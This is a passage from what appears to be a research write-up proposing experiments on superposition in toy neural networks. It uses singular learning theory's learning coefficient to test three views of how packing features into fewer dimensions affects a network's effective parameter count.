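Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented if its vector is longer than 1/2, though the exact cut-off matters little because the lengths cluster near 0 and 1. With 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, strong decay left roughly as many features represented as there were dimensions. Negative values of g left nearly all 1,000 represented.

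This control has side effects. At the same width, networks with stronger superposition also had lower loss. Weight decay also changes the lengths of the vectors and can stop a network short of a minimum of the training loss. Using behavioural loss deals with this last problem. The sampler's settings must also be the same for every network. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends a weak prior, or starting distribution, that matches the weight decay used in training, but here the prior would then differ between networks and affect the comparison. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* supports comparing networks trained with different settings by estimating λ under one fixed loss.

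A large sweep is practical. *Spectral Superposition* reports 3,200 runs with 1,024 features, covering 32 widths and 50 sparsity levels. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) repeated several settings with ten random seeds, and the losses differed too little to see in the plots. Neither study measured λ, and estimating it would need more repetition.

The data should separate sparsity from co-activation. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each active on one input in 1,000. Three datasets could keep this frequency fixed:

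- exactly one feature is active on every input, so no pair ever occurs together;
- features are independent, so each pair occurs together on one input in a million;
- nine inputs in ten are blank and the rest have ten randomly chosen active features, so each pair occurs together about nine times in a million.

Adding blank inputs to the first dataset would make the features sparser while co-activation stayed at zero.

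Each of the three comparisons needs its own runs. Varying weight decay at a fixed width of 50 changes how many features the network represents, while varying the width with the represented features fixed changes how tightly the network packs them. Comparing networks at equal loss is harder, because Shi and colleagues know of no method that reduces superposition while keeping a network's capability the same. The best option is to search the sweep for pairs with equal loss, such as a narrow, tightly packed network and a wider, less packed one, though their widths will still differ.

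Repeating the sampling at several temperatures gives estimates of λ(ε) at several loss scales, where ε is approximately the average rise in loss at each temperature. For these datasets, nβ should range from about 1,000, where a constraint from a single feature starts to become detectable, to at least 1 million, where a constraint from a single pair of independent features starts to become detectable. λ(ε) will change gradually over this range because each weight affects many pairs, whose small contributions add up.

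### What each view predicts

The predictions are clearest for the first dataset. If the network has 1,000 dimensions, each feature can have its own dimension. The loss then fixes only the features' lengths and biases, which are 2,000 parameters, because overlaps between features can become negative without changing any output. A network with 50 dimensions has 51,000 parameters, but rotations account for 1,225 directions that leave the loss unchanged, so the loss can fix at most 49,775. The table shows what each view implies for the effective parameter count 2λ of the 50-dimensional network if it represents all 1,000 features.

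| Data | Packing uses up directions | Rare co-activation preserves them | Cost depends on the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One active feature at a time | Near 49,775 | Near 2,000 | Near 2,000, as without packing |
| Features sometimes active together | Near 49,775 | Near 2,000 at coarse loss scales, rising as ε falls | The same as without packing |

The first view's prediction assumes that each added feature fixes all of its coordinates and its bias, as it did in the polygons. Here that would be 51 parameters per feature. A result near 2,000 would count strongly against this view, and the gap is wide enough that errors of 10 or 20% in the estimates would not change that conclusion.

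A count far above 2,000 on the first dataset would be evidence against the second view, because the features never occur together there. Equal counts on the second and third datasets at fine loss scales would also be evidence against it, unless the count had already reached its maximum.

If some pairs of features leak, meaning their overlap is too large for the biases to cancel, the number of constraints should be intermediate, and researchers could predict it before sampling. Each leaking pair adds at most one constraint, so the total should be about 2,000 plus the number of leaking pairs, up to the maximum of 49,775. The rule works for the hexagon, where six lengths, six biases and six leaking pairs add up to 18, which the maximum reduces to 17. In the larger network, about a tenth of the 499,500 pairs would have to leak to reach the maximum.

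The third view can be tested by checking whether 2λ stays the same when the width changes. If features sometimes occur together, it cannot stay the same at the finest loss scales, because the 1,000-dimensional network then has to keep all 499,500 overlaps at zero. This raises its effective parameter count to 501,500, which is more than the total number of parameters in the packed network. The third view can therefore hold in this model only at coarser scales. At fine scales, packing would lower the effective parameter count, which none of the three views predicts.

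The toy model only stores features, so the third view is also worth testing on a network that computes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's two 50-neuron networks suit this test because they were trained on the same data. The one trained on squared error computes half of the 100 features, while the one trained on a higher power of the error computes them all. The two are easy to tell apart because the standard deviation of the error across features is about equal to its mean in the first network, but only 3–5% of the mean in the second. These ratios barely change between random seeds.

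If the effective parameter count depends on what a network computes, it should be about twice as large for the second network as for the first. Counting directly, as for the idealised layers but without biases, gives 9,950 for both. Equal estimates under the same behavioural loss would therefore be evidence against the third view and against the claim that each added feature uses up directions.

A network with 100 neurons, one per feature, would complete the test. The third view predicts the same count for this network as for the one with 50 shared neurons, but the direct count is twice as high, at 19,900.
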